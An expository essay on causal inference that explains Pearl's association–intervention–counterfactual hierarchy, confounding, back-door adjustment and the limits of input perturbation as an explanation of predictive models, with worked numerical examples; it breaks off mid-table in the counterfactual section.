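# Why decisions need causal knowledge, and why varying a predictive model's inputs does not by itself explain its outputs

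## Prediction, intervention and counterfactual: the basic concepts

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what happens to one thing when someone changes another. It often uses the same records as prediction, and the two are easy to confuse because a model that predicts an outcome well can seem to show how to control it. A *predictive model* is a function fitted to data that takes the observed features of a case and returns an expected outcome. Whether such a model helps someone decide what to do depends on facts about causes, which its accuracy may not reflect.

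A small example from Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, makes the difference plain. A student's grade depends on the hours she studied:

Grade = α + β · Hours + ε

Here β is the number of points an extra hour brings, and ε is a noise term for everything else that moves the grade, such as luck with the questions. A teacher who has only the grades, and wants to estimate how long each student worked, can run the regression backwards:

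Hours = α′ + β′ · Grade + ε′

Both equations can fit the records well. But if the student's parents make her study one more hour, her grade goes up by β on average, whereas if the teacher gives her a few extra points, the number of hours she studied doesn't change.

Suppose students study for 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 3, that α is 30 and each hour adds 4 points to the grade, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 9. Grades then average 70, the correlation between hours and grades is 0.8, and the backwards regression has a slope of 0.16, so each additional point on the grade adds about ten minutes to the estimated study time. The regression predicts study time quite well, reducing the teacher's typical error from 3 hours to 1.8. Now suppose the teacher arbitrarily raises one student's grade from 75 to 85 and enters the new grade in the model. The estimate rises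 from 10.8 hours to 12.4, although the student's actual study time has not changed.

### Three questions

We can first ask what to expect of Y for these students when we observe that X equals x, written P(Y|X=x). For example, students who earned an 85 studied for an average of 12.4 hours. This question is about *association*, which is any statistical dependence between variables, whatever its cause.

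We can also ask what Y would be if someone set X to x. This is written P(Y|do(X=x)), where "do" means that the value is set from outside. If the teacher gives everybody an 85, study time still averages 10 hours. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain that P(Y|X=x) describes only the cases in which X happened to be x, while P(Y|do(X=x)) describes the whole population after X is set to x. One of their examples is the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change that pressure.

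The remaining kind of question, a *counterfactual*, is about a particular past case: given what did happen, what would Y have been if X had been different? Suppose a student worked 8 hours and got a 70, which is 8 points above the average for students who worked that long. With 10 hours she would have got 78, rather than the 10-hour average of 70, provided that whatever earned her the extra 8 points was still in place.

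The last two questions are easy to confuse because both contain the word "would". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to show the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the average effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you the $10,000.

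The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, or seeing, doing and imagining. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives an everyday case of each:

- A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and sales records suffice to establish it.
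- What would happen if the shop doubled its price is a matter the records do not settle, because customers may react differently from the way they did on earlier occasions when the price was high.
- What Joe would earn had he finished college, given his actual salary and his two years there, is out of reach even for a controlled experiment, since nobody can send the same Joe through the same years again.

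Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that data from a lower level are almost always not enough to answer questions at a higher level.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

The correlation between hours and grades is 0.8 whichever variable comes first, so the direction of causation has to come from other information. An analyst records that direction in a *causal graph*, a diagram of variables in which an arrow, or *edge*, from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, so an arrow from smoking to heart disease may become a chain of five arrows once somebody adds the physiology. The graphs here contain no loops, so following the arrows forward never leads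 back to the start. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. As Wang and colleagues explain, including an arrow allows for a possible direct effect, whereas omitting it means assuming there is none.

A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable in the graph, which gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The equations and a probability distribution for the noise terms together determine how likely each combination of values is, and what happens under an *intervention*. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

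Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which someone rolls two dice and an observer learns only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. The difference is zero in 6 of the 36 possible rolls, a probability of 1/6. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is certain to be zero. If someone instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, this is an intervention, written do(X=2). It replaces the rule "add the dice" with the constant 2 but doesn't affect the dice, so the probability of a zero difference remains 1/6. The sum and difference are statistically dependent because the same dice determine both, but neither causes the other.

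Most cases of practical interest have an arrow of the kind one hopes for and a misleading association on top of it. Wang and colleagues use a job-training programme. Let A stand for enrolment, Y for finding work, and L for what people bring with them, such as schooling and motivation. Motivated people enrol more often, and they also find work more often whether they enrol or not. The graph has three edges:

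L → A, L → Y, A → Y

Suppose an agency now assigns people to the programme, and they no longer choose for themselves. Motivation has no further say in who enrols, so the edge from L to A disappears:

L → Y, A → Y

Motivation still helps people find work, and so does the programme, if it ever did. What changes is the mix of people at each value of A, and this is visible in the formulas, where the sum runs over the values l of L:

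P(Y|A=a) = Σ P(l|a) · P(Y|a, l)

P(Y|do(A=a)) = Σ P(l) · P(Y|a, l)

The first formula weights each kind of person by their share of those who chose a, and the second by their share of the population. Suppose half of all people are motivated, and 80% of the motivated enrol, compared with 20% of the others. The programme raises everyone's chance of work by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70% for the motivated and from 30% to 40% for the rest. Then 64% of participants find work, against 36% of non-participants. This 28-point gap is useful to a caseworker predicting which clients will have jobs next year, but a minister who wants to know what the programme does needs the 10-point effect. The second formula is the simplest form of *back-door adjustment*, which recovers the effect of an intervention from observational data by averaging over variables such as L. It gives the right answer here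 because we assume a graph in which L is the only common cause of A and Y.

In the job-training case, the association at least has the right sign. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where it has the wrong one. Physicians there give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and a second treatment to everyone else, and no patient in the oldest fifth recovers on either. With the example's free parameter set at 0.2, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for the first treatment and 25% for the second. But 40% of all patients would recover if everyone received the first treatment, compared with 20% if everyone received the second.

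All of this assumes that changing how X gets its value leaves every other mechanism unchanged, which statisticians call *autonomy* or modularity. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when giving a treatment changes how a patient behaves or reports the outcome, because the old equation for Y then no longer applies. The intervention must also be specific enough to carry out. They give the effect of obesity on heart disease as an example where it is not. A person can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, and there is no reason to expect each to affect the heart equally, so "set body mass index to 25" is not specific enough.

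### Confounders, mediators, colliders and proxies

Four words describe where a third variable stands in relation to a cause and an outcome of interest, and they recur throughout the literature.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither causes the other. Motivation was a confounder in the job-training case. In *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, Glymour (2026) gives the example of income, which affects both what people eat and how much they exercise. People who seldom exercise may therefore eat worse on average. If income is the only link between the two habits, the association disappears among people with the same income.

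A *mediator* lies on the path from cause to outcome. For example, regular exercise lowers cholesterol, which reduces the risk of a heart attack. An analyst who compares only people with equal cholesterol leaves out that part of the benefit and so underestimates how much exercise helps. In the data a mediator can look like a confounder, because it varies with both the cause and the outcome, and holding it fixed weakens the association between them. The difference is that a confounder influences the cause instead of being influenced by it. The analyst should adjust for the confounder but, when estimating the total effect, not for the mediator.

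With a *collider*, the arrows run the other way, from two variables into a common effect. For example, burglars and small earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, an online introduction to the subject, gives an example in which the probability of a burglar is about 63% when the alarm rings. Learning that there was an earthquake lowers it to about 2%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated overall and are associated only among the occasions when the alarm rang. Selecting cases by a common effect, such as by studying only hospital patients, can create associations in the same way.

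A *proxy* is a variable that stands in for another because the two vary together. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a series of large, representative surveys in which people without gum disease consistently own more bookshelves. People with more income and education tend to own more shelves, and income and education also lead to regular dental care and better hygiene. A dentist could reasonably use bookshelves to guess who has gum disease, but buying them would not prevent it. In the backwards regression, the grade is a proxy for hours of study, which is why the teacher's generosity made the model's prediction wrong.

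These labels describe positions in a graph, so a variable's label can depend on the question. Cholesterol is a mediator in a study of how exercise affects heart attacks. If the study is about the effect of cholesterol, then cholesterol is the cause under investigation, and exercise becomes a possible confounder if it also protects the heart by other routes.

### Two claims about predictive models

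These distinctions support the first claim, that decisions require knowledge of causal edges. Someone choosing an action wants to know its effect, P(Y|do(X=x)), but a predictive model supplies P(Y|X=x). The two can be equal, as they are for the student who wonders how much an extra hour will help, because nothing in the example causes both her hours and her grade. They differ for the teacher with the red pen. The correlation is the same for both people, so to work out which of their plans will succeed, they need to know that there is an edge from hours to grade and none from grade to hours.

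The second claim is that varying a model's inputs does not by itself explain its outputs. Analysts often examine models that are too complicated to read by changing one or more inputs, keeping the trained model fixed, and recording how the output changes. This is called *input perturbation*. Its results are easy to misdescribe because a *feature* is a property in the world, such as a person's income, while a *model input* is the number someone enters to represent it.

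Zhao and Hastie list three things people may mean when they call a variable important: that the fitted function changes a lot when the variable changes, that the model predicts worse without it, or that the outcome itself would change if someone intervened on it. Grades are important to the backwards regression in the first two senses but not in the third. Raising the grade input by ten points adds 1.6 hours to the output. That correctly describes the fitted line, but it does not explain why any student worked as long as she did, or show that the line has that slope because studying raises grades.

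Decisions need causal knowledge only under certain conditions, which concern how the choice is made and what the person choosing already knows. Whether varying a predictive model's inputs is enough by itself to explain its outputs depends on whether one wants to explain the trained function or the world its data describe, and on how the inputs depend on one another.

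## Why the same data can support opposite decisions

In the study-time example, everybody knows in advance that studying affects grades and that grades do not affect studying. Often nobody has such knowledge. The argument that the records cannot supply it has three premises. It concerns the *observational distribution*, the full table of how often each combination of values occurs when nobody intervenes.

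1. To choose between options is to compare the results of interventions, such as do(X=1) and do(X=0).
2. More than one causal model fits any observational distribution.
3. Models that fit the same distribution can disagree about the results of those interventions, and even about which option is better.
4. So the observational distribution alone does not rank the options.

Evidential decision theorists reject the first premise, because they judge an act by the outcomes they would expect if they learned that someone had done it. The second and third premises are mathematical, and a four-cell table is enough to show both.

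### One table, four causal models

Suppose a health service has records on a herbal tonic. Let X=1 mean that a person takes the tonic and Y=1 that she is healthy at the end of the year. Half the population takes it, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Of those who take it, 80% are healthy (P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8), compared with 20% of those who don't (P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2). The service is considering whether to give the tonic to everyone.

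The tonic may work (X → Y). If nothing else connects X and Y, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.8 and P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.2, the same as in the records.

Alternatively, health may affect whether people buy the tonic (Y → X). If half the population is already healthy, and 80% of healthy people buy the tonic compared with 20% of the rest, the result is the same table. But giving everyone the tonic would not change their health, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5.

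Alternatively, a hidden variable U may cause both X and Y (X ← U → Y). Suppose U is wealth, half the population is wealthy, and all wealthy people buy the tonic but nobody else does. If 80% of the wealthy and 20% of the others are healthy whether or not they drink the tonic, the table is the same as before, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is again 0.5.

Finally, wealth may cause both while the tonic does harm. The wealthy half still buys all the tonic. Without it every wealthy person would be healthy, and with it 80% are. Of the others, 20% are healthy without the tonic and none would be with it. The records contain only wealthy people who take it and poorer people who don't, which gives the familiar 80% and 20%. The interventions give:

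P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

| What lies behind the records | Healthy if everyone takes it | Healthy if nobody does | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tonic works | 80% | 20% | Hand it out |
| Healthy people buy it | 50% | 50% | Save the money |
| Wealth leads to both | 50% | 50% | Save the money |
| Wealth leads to both, and the tonic harms | 40% | 60% | Withdraw it |

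The fourth model gives the tonic the worst effect consistent with the data. Healthy people who took the tonic make up 40% of the population. We don't know how the half who didn't take it would have responded to it, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) could be anything from 0.4, if none of them would have been healthy, to 0.9, if all of them would have been. The same reasoning puts P(Y=1|do(X=0)) between 0.1 and 0.6, so the effect of the tonic lies between −0.2 and +0.8.

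When X and Y are binary, an interval calculated this way always has a width of one and includes zero. A table can rule out harm only if X and Y match in every case, and even then the effect may be zero. Researchers call this approach *partial identification*. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes it as a trade-off between informative and credible conclusions, since each added assumption narrows the interval but might be false. If the health service knew that the tonic never made anyone worse, the interval would shrink to between 0 and 0.8. That would justify handing out a free tonic, although its benefit would remain unknown.

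### Chains that run both ways

Two correlated variables offer few clues about direction. Three variables offer more, because some of them may be independent of each other once a third is known. Suppose a, b and c pass along a yes-or-no message. Person a starts with either answer equally often, b mishears a 10% of the time, and c mishears b 20% of the time. The graph is a → b → c, and the probability of any combination of answers is

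P(a, b, c) = P(a) · P(b|a) · P(c|b)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(a) · P(b|a) equals P(b) · P(a|b), since both are the probability of a and b together. In the same way, P(b) · P(c|b) equals P(c) · P(b|c). Substituting one after the other gives

P(a, b, c) = P(c) · P(b|c) · P(a|b)

This is the formula for the reversed chain, c → b → a. Both chains imply that a and c are independent given b, and neither implies any other independence, so nobody can tell from a record of the three answers who started the message. An intervention would distinguish the chains, because if someone makes a say yes, c says yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in the first chain and 0.5 in the reversed chain. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models of this form to show that independences are not enough for causal inference.

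Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. The fork a ← b → c is equivalent to the chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c. The collider a → b ← c is not equivalent to these three, because it makes a and c independent until b is known. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. These colliders make it possible to learn the directions of some edges from data.

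A *Bayesian network* stores a probability distribution compactly, as a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. People often take the graph's arrows for causes. The online essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* builds two networks from the same records of rain, a sprinkler, and whether a pavement is wet and slippery. The standard procedure takes the variables in some order and draws arrows only from earlier ones to later ones. Starting with rain produces a sensible graph, but starting with the wet pavement produces arrows from the pavement to the rain and the sprinkler. Both networks give a 1/4 probability of rain, and they agree on every other question about the records. But if someone keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin, the probability of rain stays at 1/4 in the first network and drops sharply in the second.

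### The causal hierarchy theorem

These cases are typical, as the *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues shows. The theorem covers structural causal models without loops over a fixed, finite set of observed variables. Interventions *collapse* to observations for a given model if every model with the same observational distribution also gives the same results for every intervention. Counterfactuals collapse to interventions if every model that agrees with the given one on all observations and interventions also agrees on all counterfactuals. The theorem shows that the models for which either collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so the three levels are distinct for almost all models.

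The theorem treats two models as the same if they agree on every counterfactual probability, and therefore on every interventional and observational probability. Each model is then a list of numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a space with many dimensions. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have no volume (Lebesgue measure) in this space, just as a line drawn on a page has no area. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being an exception. The world's mechanisms were not picked this way, so the theorem does not rule out that a particular system is an exception.

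When there are two or more variables, observations never determine the effects of interventions, and the numbered argument depends on this result. The proof constructs a rival to any given model. If some variables in the model depend on others, the rival has a single hidden cause that drives every observed variable. The rival reproduces the table exactly, but none of its observed variables affects another, so intervening on one does not change the others.

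If no variable in the original model depends on another, the rival contains a dependence that shows only under intervention. Suppose that in the original, X and Y are the results of two separate fair coins, U₁ and U₂. In the rival, X is 1 when the coins match and 0 when they differ. Y equals U₁, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, U₁ is 0 and U₂ is 1. Without intervention, this combination never occurs, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ. X and Y are therefore uncorrelated in both models. But do(X=1) makes Y=1 with probability 1/2 in the original and 3/4 in the rival. If X is a treatment and Y is recovery, the treatment could therefore raise the recovery rate by 25 percentage points even though the population's records show no association between the two.

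The exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals, as in a system where Y copies X. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to coarser models, whose variables summarise groups of more detailed ones. In these models too, a match at a lower level almost never guarantees a match at a higher one.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) replace volume with a notion of smallness that is linked to testing. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests whose chance of accepting it approaches 1 as data accumulate if it is true, and stays below a fixed bound if it is false. The cases in which experiments determine all counterfactuals form a *meagre* set, which has so many gaps that it contains no verifiable hypothesis. No amount of experimentation can therefore verify an assumption that allows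 people to infer every counterfactual from experiments, even if they know the time order of all the variables. The point is simpler for the step from observations to interventions, because the four models of the tonic imply the same table and no test on that table can favour one of them.

### How much is missing

These theorems show that the observational distribution lacks information needed to state the results of interventions, but they don't measure how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts the additional bits of information needed.

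One of his constructions can be described with ten lamps that are always either all on or all off, each half of the time. One lamp follows a hidden switch, and every other lamp copies another lamp. There are 10⁹ ways to wire them, so specifying the wiring takes about 30 bits. Watching the lamps provides none of those bits, because every wiring produces the same pattern. But forcing one lamp off also turns off the lamps that copy it, directly or through other lamps, and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone who wants to darken the room by unplugging a single lamp therefore has to know which one follows the switch.

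A denser system has one master lamp and two rows of ten. A lamp in the second row lights only if the master and every first-row lamp connected to it are on. The 100 possible connections allow 2¹⁰⁰ wirings, so the gap is 100 bits. A learner that only watches, however long, has at most a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of predicting the results of all interventions correctly. Ten experiments, each forcing off one first-row lamp, reveal the whole wiring, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer.

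Real data are rarely as uninformative as the lamp data, which contain only two of the possible patterns. Emadi also considers distributions in which every combination of values sometimes occurs and every independence in the data reflects the graph. Even then, a typical distribution over ten variables fits a different causal model for each of the 3,628,800 possible orderings of the variables, which leaves a gap of about 22 bits. If the graph is known, every combination occurs, and the noise terms are independent, the gap shrinks to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of variables. If there are hidden common causes, a gap that grows with the number of variables can remain even when the graph is known.

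A person with one choice to make does not need all these bits. The models in which healthy people buy the tonic and in which wealth leads to both have different graphs, but they predict the same result for every intervention on the tonic, so the health service does not need to find out which is right. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The procedure starts with a set of candidate models that fit the observations and looks for an intervention for which their predictions differ. The experimenter carries out that intervention on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. The experimenter repeats these steps until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost would distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the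 original candidates, those that remain all correctly predict the result of every such intervention.

They also prove that if two candidates fit equally well but disagree on some share of interventions, any method of choosing between them from observation alone will, in the worse case, be wrong on at least half that share on average, however large the sample. In their experiment, neural networks learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour varied with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the experimenters edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

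The condition about the candidates is important because some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. The certificates could then be invalid without any sign of it. Twenty random checks detected 69% of the invalid certificates.

### Where the missing arrows come from

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto for this subject is "no causes in, no causes out". Causal knowledge can enter an analysis in several ways, which differ in how much they settle and how much they require us to assume.

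Randomisation settles the most, because when a coin flip determines who gets the tonic, wealth, health and other factors no longer do. This removes every arrow into X, so in the trial P(Y|X=x) equals P(Y|do(X=x)). The health service would see 80% against 20%, 50% against 50%, or 40% against 60%, and would know what to do in each case. The experimenter doesn't have to list or measure the possible confounders, but still needs some modest causal knowledge, namely that nothing that affects health affects the coin, and that the coin affects health only through the tonic. The trial also shows only what the tonic does. Finding out whether health affects people's purchases would take a different experiment.

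Time order is easier to establish but rules out less. An effect doesn't precede its cause, so if people began taking the tonic before the year in question, their health at the end of that year can't be why they started. That eliminates one of the four models. But one event can precede another without causing it, as a barometer's fall precedes a storm, and the three remaining models still include one in which the tonic works and one in which it harms.

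Background knowledge comes from earlier experiments, an understanding of the mechanism, or ordinary experience, such as knowing that wet pavements don't cause rain. In a causal graph it mostly takes the form of missing arrows, which may not be testable with the data. Pearl points this out for the simplest graph with a confounder, in which Z affects X and Y, and X affects Y. Every pair of variables is connected, so the graph implies no independence that the data could contradict, and any estimate that relies on the graph depends entirely on its assumptions.

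The remaining possibility is a *discovery algorithm*, which looks for causal structure in the data. One family of these algorithms tests for independences. Suppose a and c are independent, both are associated with b, and a and c become associated once b is known. Then b is a collider, meaning that arrows run into it from both a and c. This inference usually requires that no hidden variable is a common cause of the observed ones. It also requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Even with both assumptions, these algorithms cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs, which imply the same independences, such as a → b → c and its reverse.

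Another family uses the shape of the noise. When two dice are rolled, the sum is spread over six equally likely values, whatever the first die shows. But the spread of the first die depends on the sum. A sum of 12 means the first die shows a six, while a sum of 7 is compatible with any number. So only the direction from the first die to the sum fits the description "effect equals cause plus independent noise". Ibeling and Icard note that observational data are enough to recover the whole model if the effects are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes. With bell-curve noise the asymmetry disappears, which is why a regression of grades on hours can fit as well as one of hours on grades.

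Supporters of faithfulness argue that exact cancellations have measure zero for any given graph, an argument like the one behind the hierarchy theorem. Ibeling and Icard reply that not all small sets are alike, and that it is reasonable to ask for a further reason before ignoring one. Near-cancellations are also a practical problem, because they have positive measure and a finite sample may not distinguish them from exact ones.

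### Adjusting for a measured confounder

When no trial is possible, back-door adjustment may still give the answer, as it did for the job-training programme, and the graph shows which variables to adjust for. A *back-door path* from X to Y begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. It can carry association between X and Y that is not due to X's effect on Y. Holding fixed a common cause or an intermediate link in a chain blocks the path it is on. A collider already blocks its path, but holding it or one of its effects fixed opens the path. A set of variables Z meets the *back-door criterion* if it contains no effects of X, direct or indirect, and blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

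Given such a set, the adjustment formula follows in three steps. The first is a rule of probability, which splits the result of the intervention according to the values of Z:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) · P(z|do(x))

Since X does not affect Z, setting X leaves the distribution of Z as it was, so P(z|do(x)) = P(z):

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) · P(z)

Among cases with the same value of Z, no back-door path is open. Any association that remains between X and Y is due to the effect of X, and it makes no difference whether someone set X to x or merely observed it there:

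P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z) · P(z)

The right-hand side contains only observable quantities. A partial dependence plot, a common way of examining a trained model, computes the same average when the other inputs are exactly the variables in Z.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that we can calculate in full. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it. Some patients have an unmeasured natural resistance to the disease that affects both their blood pressure and their survival.

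| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones. Most of the treated have high blood pressure, and those patients do well with or without the drug. Blood pressure meets the back-door criterion even though resistance is hidden, because the doctors go by blood pressure alone and the only back-door paths run through it. The formula weights each row by its share of all patients:

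P(survive|do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25

P(survive|do(no drug)) = 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40

Giving the drug to everyone would therefore lead to more deaths than giving it to nobody. According to the table, giving it only to patients with high blood pressure would be better than either policy, with 47% of all patients surviving.

The calculation requires both treated and untreated patients in each row, since otherwise one of the survival rates would be missing. It also requires a set Z that meets the criterion, and sometimes no such set exists. Other methods work in some of these cases, including one that uses a measured mediator. In other cases, the graph and the observational data do not determine the effect. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. Two models share this graph and the same observational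 distribution, but do(X=1) makes Y=1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

### Would enough data make the graph unnecessary?

Wang and colleagues describe graphs as one of three frameworks for causal inference. An analyst can do without a graph by stating the same assumptions in equations or in terms of potential outcomes. One could also object that graphs make up for small or incomplete datasets, and that someone with enough data would not need the assumptions in any form.

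We cannot tell the four models of the tonic apart by collecting more cases. More cases bring the recorded frequencies closer to the true distribution, but that distribution is the same under all four models. More records can help if some come from interventions and are labeled as such, but those records already contain the causal information.

Another suggestion is to prefer the simplest model that fits. In the comments on *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, one reader notes that the sensible network for the wet pavement needs eight numbers and the absurd one nine, so choosing the simpler network gives the right answer without any intervention. A second reader keeps the same table but relabels the variables as camping, swimming, eating s'mores and being tired. Now the nine-number network is the plausible one, and choosing the simpler network gives the wrong answer. The reply is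 that real camping records would not look like that table, because swimming and tiredness would be associated unless the effects of camping and swimming on tiredness cancelled exactly. Preferring simplicity therefore amounts to assuming faithfulness, which is often reasonable but not guaranteed. It also cannot distinguish between Markov-equivalent graphs, such as the chain a → b → c and its reverse, which both take five numbers when the variables are yes-or-no.

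Recording more variables is more likely to reveal the direction of causation than collecting more cases. Suppose camping and swimming are correlated and nobody knows which leads to which. If people swim more on Tuesdays, and Tuesdays have nothing to do with camping, then swimming is a collider, a common effect of camping and the day of the week, so camping leads to swimming. But this works only if someone has recorded a suitable variable and no hidden cause interferes. Weak effects make it harder still. If a affects b and b affects c, each with a correlation of 0.1, then a and c have a correlation of only 0.01. If b were a collider instead, a and c would be uncorrelated, so telling the two structures apart requires distinguishing 0.01 from zero, which takes around 40,000 cases.

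Measuring the right variables is also not enough without knowing how they relate. In the earlier table of blood pressure and survival, suppose that the drug raises blood pressure, rather than doctors prescribing the drug in response to blood pressure. With no hidden causes, this graph fits the same records. Blood pressure is now a mediator, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. The raw comparison of 74% with 32% is correct, and everyone should get the drug. Two analysts with unlimited data on all three variables would give opposite advice if they disagreed about whether the blood pressure came before the prescription.

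A complete causal graph is often unnecessary. Adjusting for every recorded variable that the treatment does not affect gives the correct answer if the records include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and no other common causes are hidden. The analyst must be able to identify the variables that the treatment does not affect, and the order of events may be enough for that. It is harder to establish whether a common cause is missing, because the records would look the same either way.

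## What would have happened in a particular case

Back-door adjustment gives the average result of an intervention across a population, but people often want to know what would have happened in a particular case. A woman who enrolled in the job-training programme and found work may wonder whether she would have found it anyway. Her question is a counterfactual, and she may not be able to answer it even if she knows exactly what the programme does on average.

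### Two kinds of "if"

A standard example, usually credited to the philosopher Ernest Adams, uses the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The sentence with "did" is an *indicative* conditional, and it is true because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. The sentence with "would have" is a *subjunctive* conditional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that it is false as far as we know, because Oswald acted alone. When we evaluate the indicative, we keep everything we have learned, including Kennedy's death, and change our view of who was responsible. For the subjunctive, we keep the events leading up to the shooting and let the consequences change.

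Adams held that we can assert an indicative to the extent that its second half is probable given its first. Predictive models also estimate conditional probabilities, so changing the input to one answers an indicative question. Suppose a model of the job-training records takes only enrolment as its input and returns 64% for participants and 36% for everyone else. If an analyst changes the woman's input from "enrolled" to "not enrolled", the output falls to 36%. This is a good answer if the analyst doesn't know whether she found work and suspects that the file is wrong about her enrolment.

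It is a poor guide to how she would have fared without the programme. Four-fifths of participants are motivated, and without the programme 60% of motivated people and 30% of the others find work. So 54% of participants (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) would have found work without it. Even this figure leaves out the fact that she did find work.

Grammar is only a rough guide to which question someone is asking. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington imagines that the FBI had narrowed its suspects to Oswald and a man named Jones. If someone asked the director why she brought Jones in, she might reply, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." Her sentence is subjunctive, but she is describing what the evidence suggested about who the murderer was.

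### Abduction, action and prediction

Given a structural causal model, Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise terms from what happened.
2. *Action*: apply the intervention do(X=x′).
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome, using the inferred noise and the altered equations.

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, write Yₓ(u) for the value that Y takes when X is set to x and the noise terms have the values u. Nobody observes the noise in practice, so an analyst usually has to average over all the values of u that fit the facts:

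P(Yₓ′ = y′ | X=x, Y=y) = Σ P(u|x, y), summing over each u for which Yₓ′(u) = y′

The online essay *What is a Counterfactual* applies the three steps to a dice game in which a player wins if her guess is within one of the number rolled. Mary guesses 2 and loses. A roll of 1, 2 or 3 would have won, so the die must have shown 4, 5 or 6. If she had guessed 4 on the same roll, she would have won with a 4 or a 5 but not with a 6, so her chance of winning would have been 2/3. Before the roll, a guess of 4 had only a 1/2 chance of winning.

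This calculation assumes that the die would have landed the same way whatever Mary guessed. Suppose instead that the dealer chooses which hand to roll with based on the player's guess. A different guess would then have led to a different roll. We learn nothing about that roll from Mary's loss, so her chance of winning with a 4 would again be 1/2. Players who tried every guess thousands of times with both kinds of dealer would win equally often with each.

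### Two models that no trial can tell apart

A smaller example shows the same problem with nothing but a coin. Let X be a treatment, Y survival, and U an unmeasured trait that is 1 for a random half of patients and 0 for the rest. Here are two possible equations for survival:

No-effect model: Y = U

Mixed-effect model: Y = X xor U

"Xor", short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they are the same. In the no-effect model, half of patients survive with or without the treatment. In the mixed-effect model, the treatment saves the half of patients with U=0, who would die without it, and kills the half with U=1, who would survive without it.

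Under either model, a randomised trial gives a survival rate of 0.5 in both arms. But we may also want to know whether a particular patient who received the treatment and survived (X=1, Y=1) would have survived without it.

| Step | No-effect model | Mixed-effect model |
|---|---|---|
| Infer U from X=1, Y=1 | U = 1 | 1 = 1 xor U, so U = 0 |
| Change X | X = 0 | X = 0 |
| Recompute Y | Y = U = 1 | Y = 0 xor 0 = 0 |

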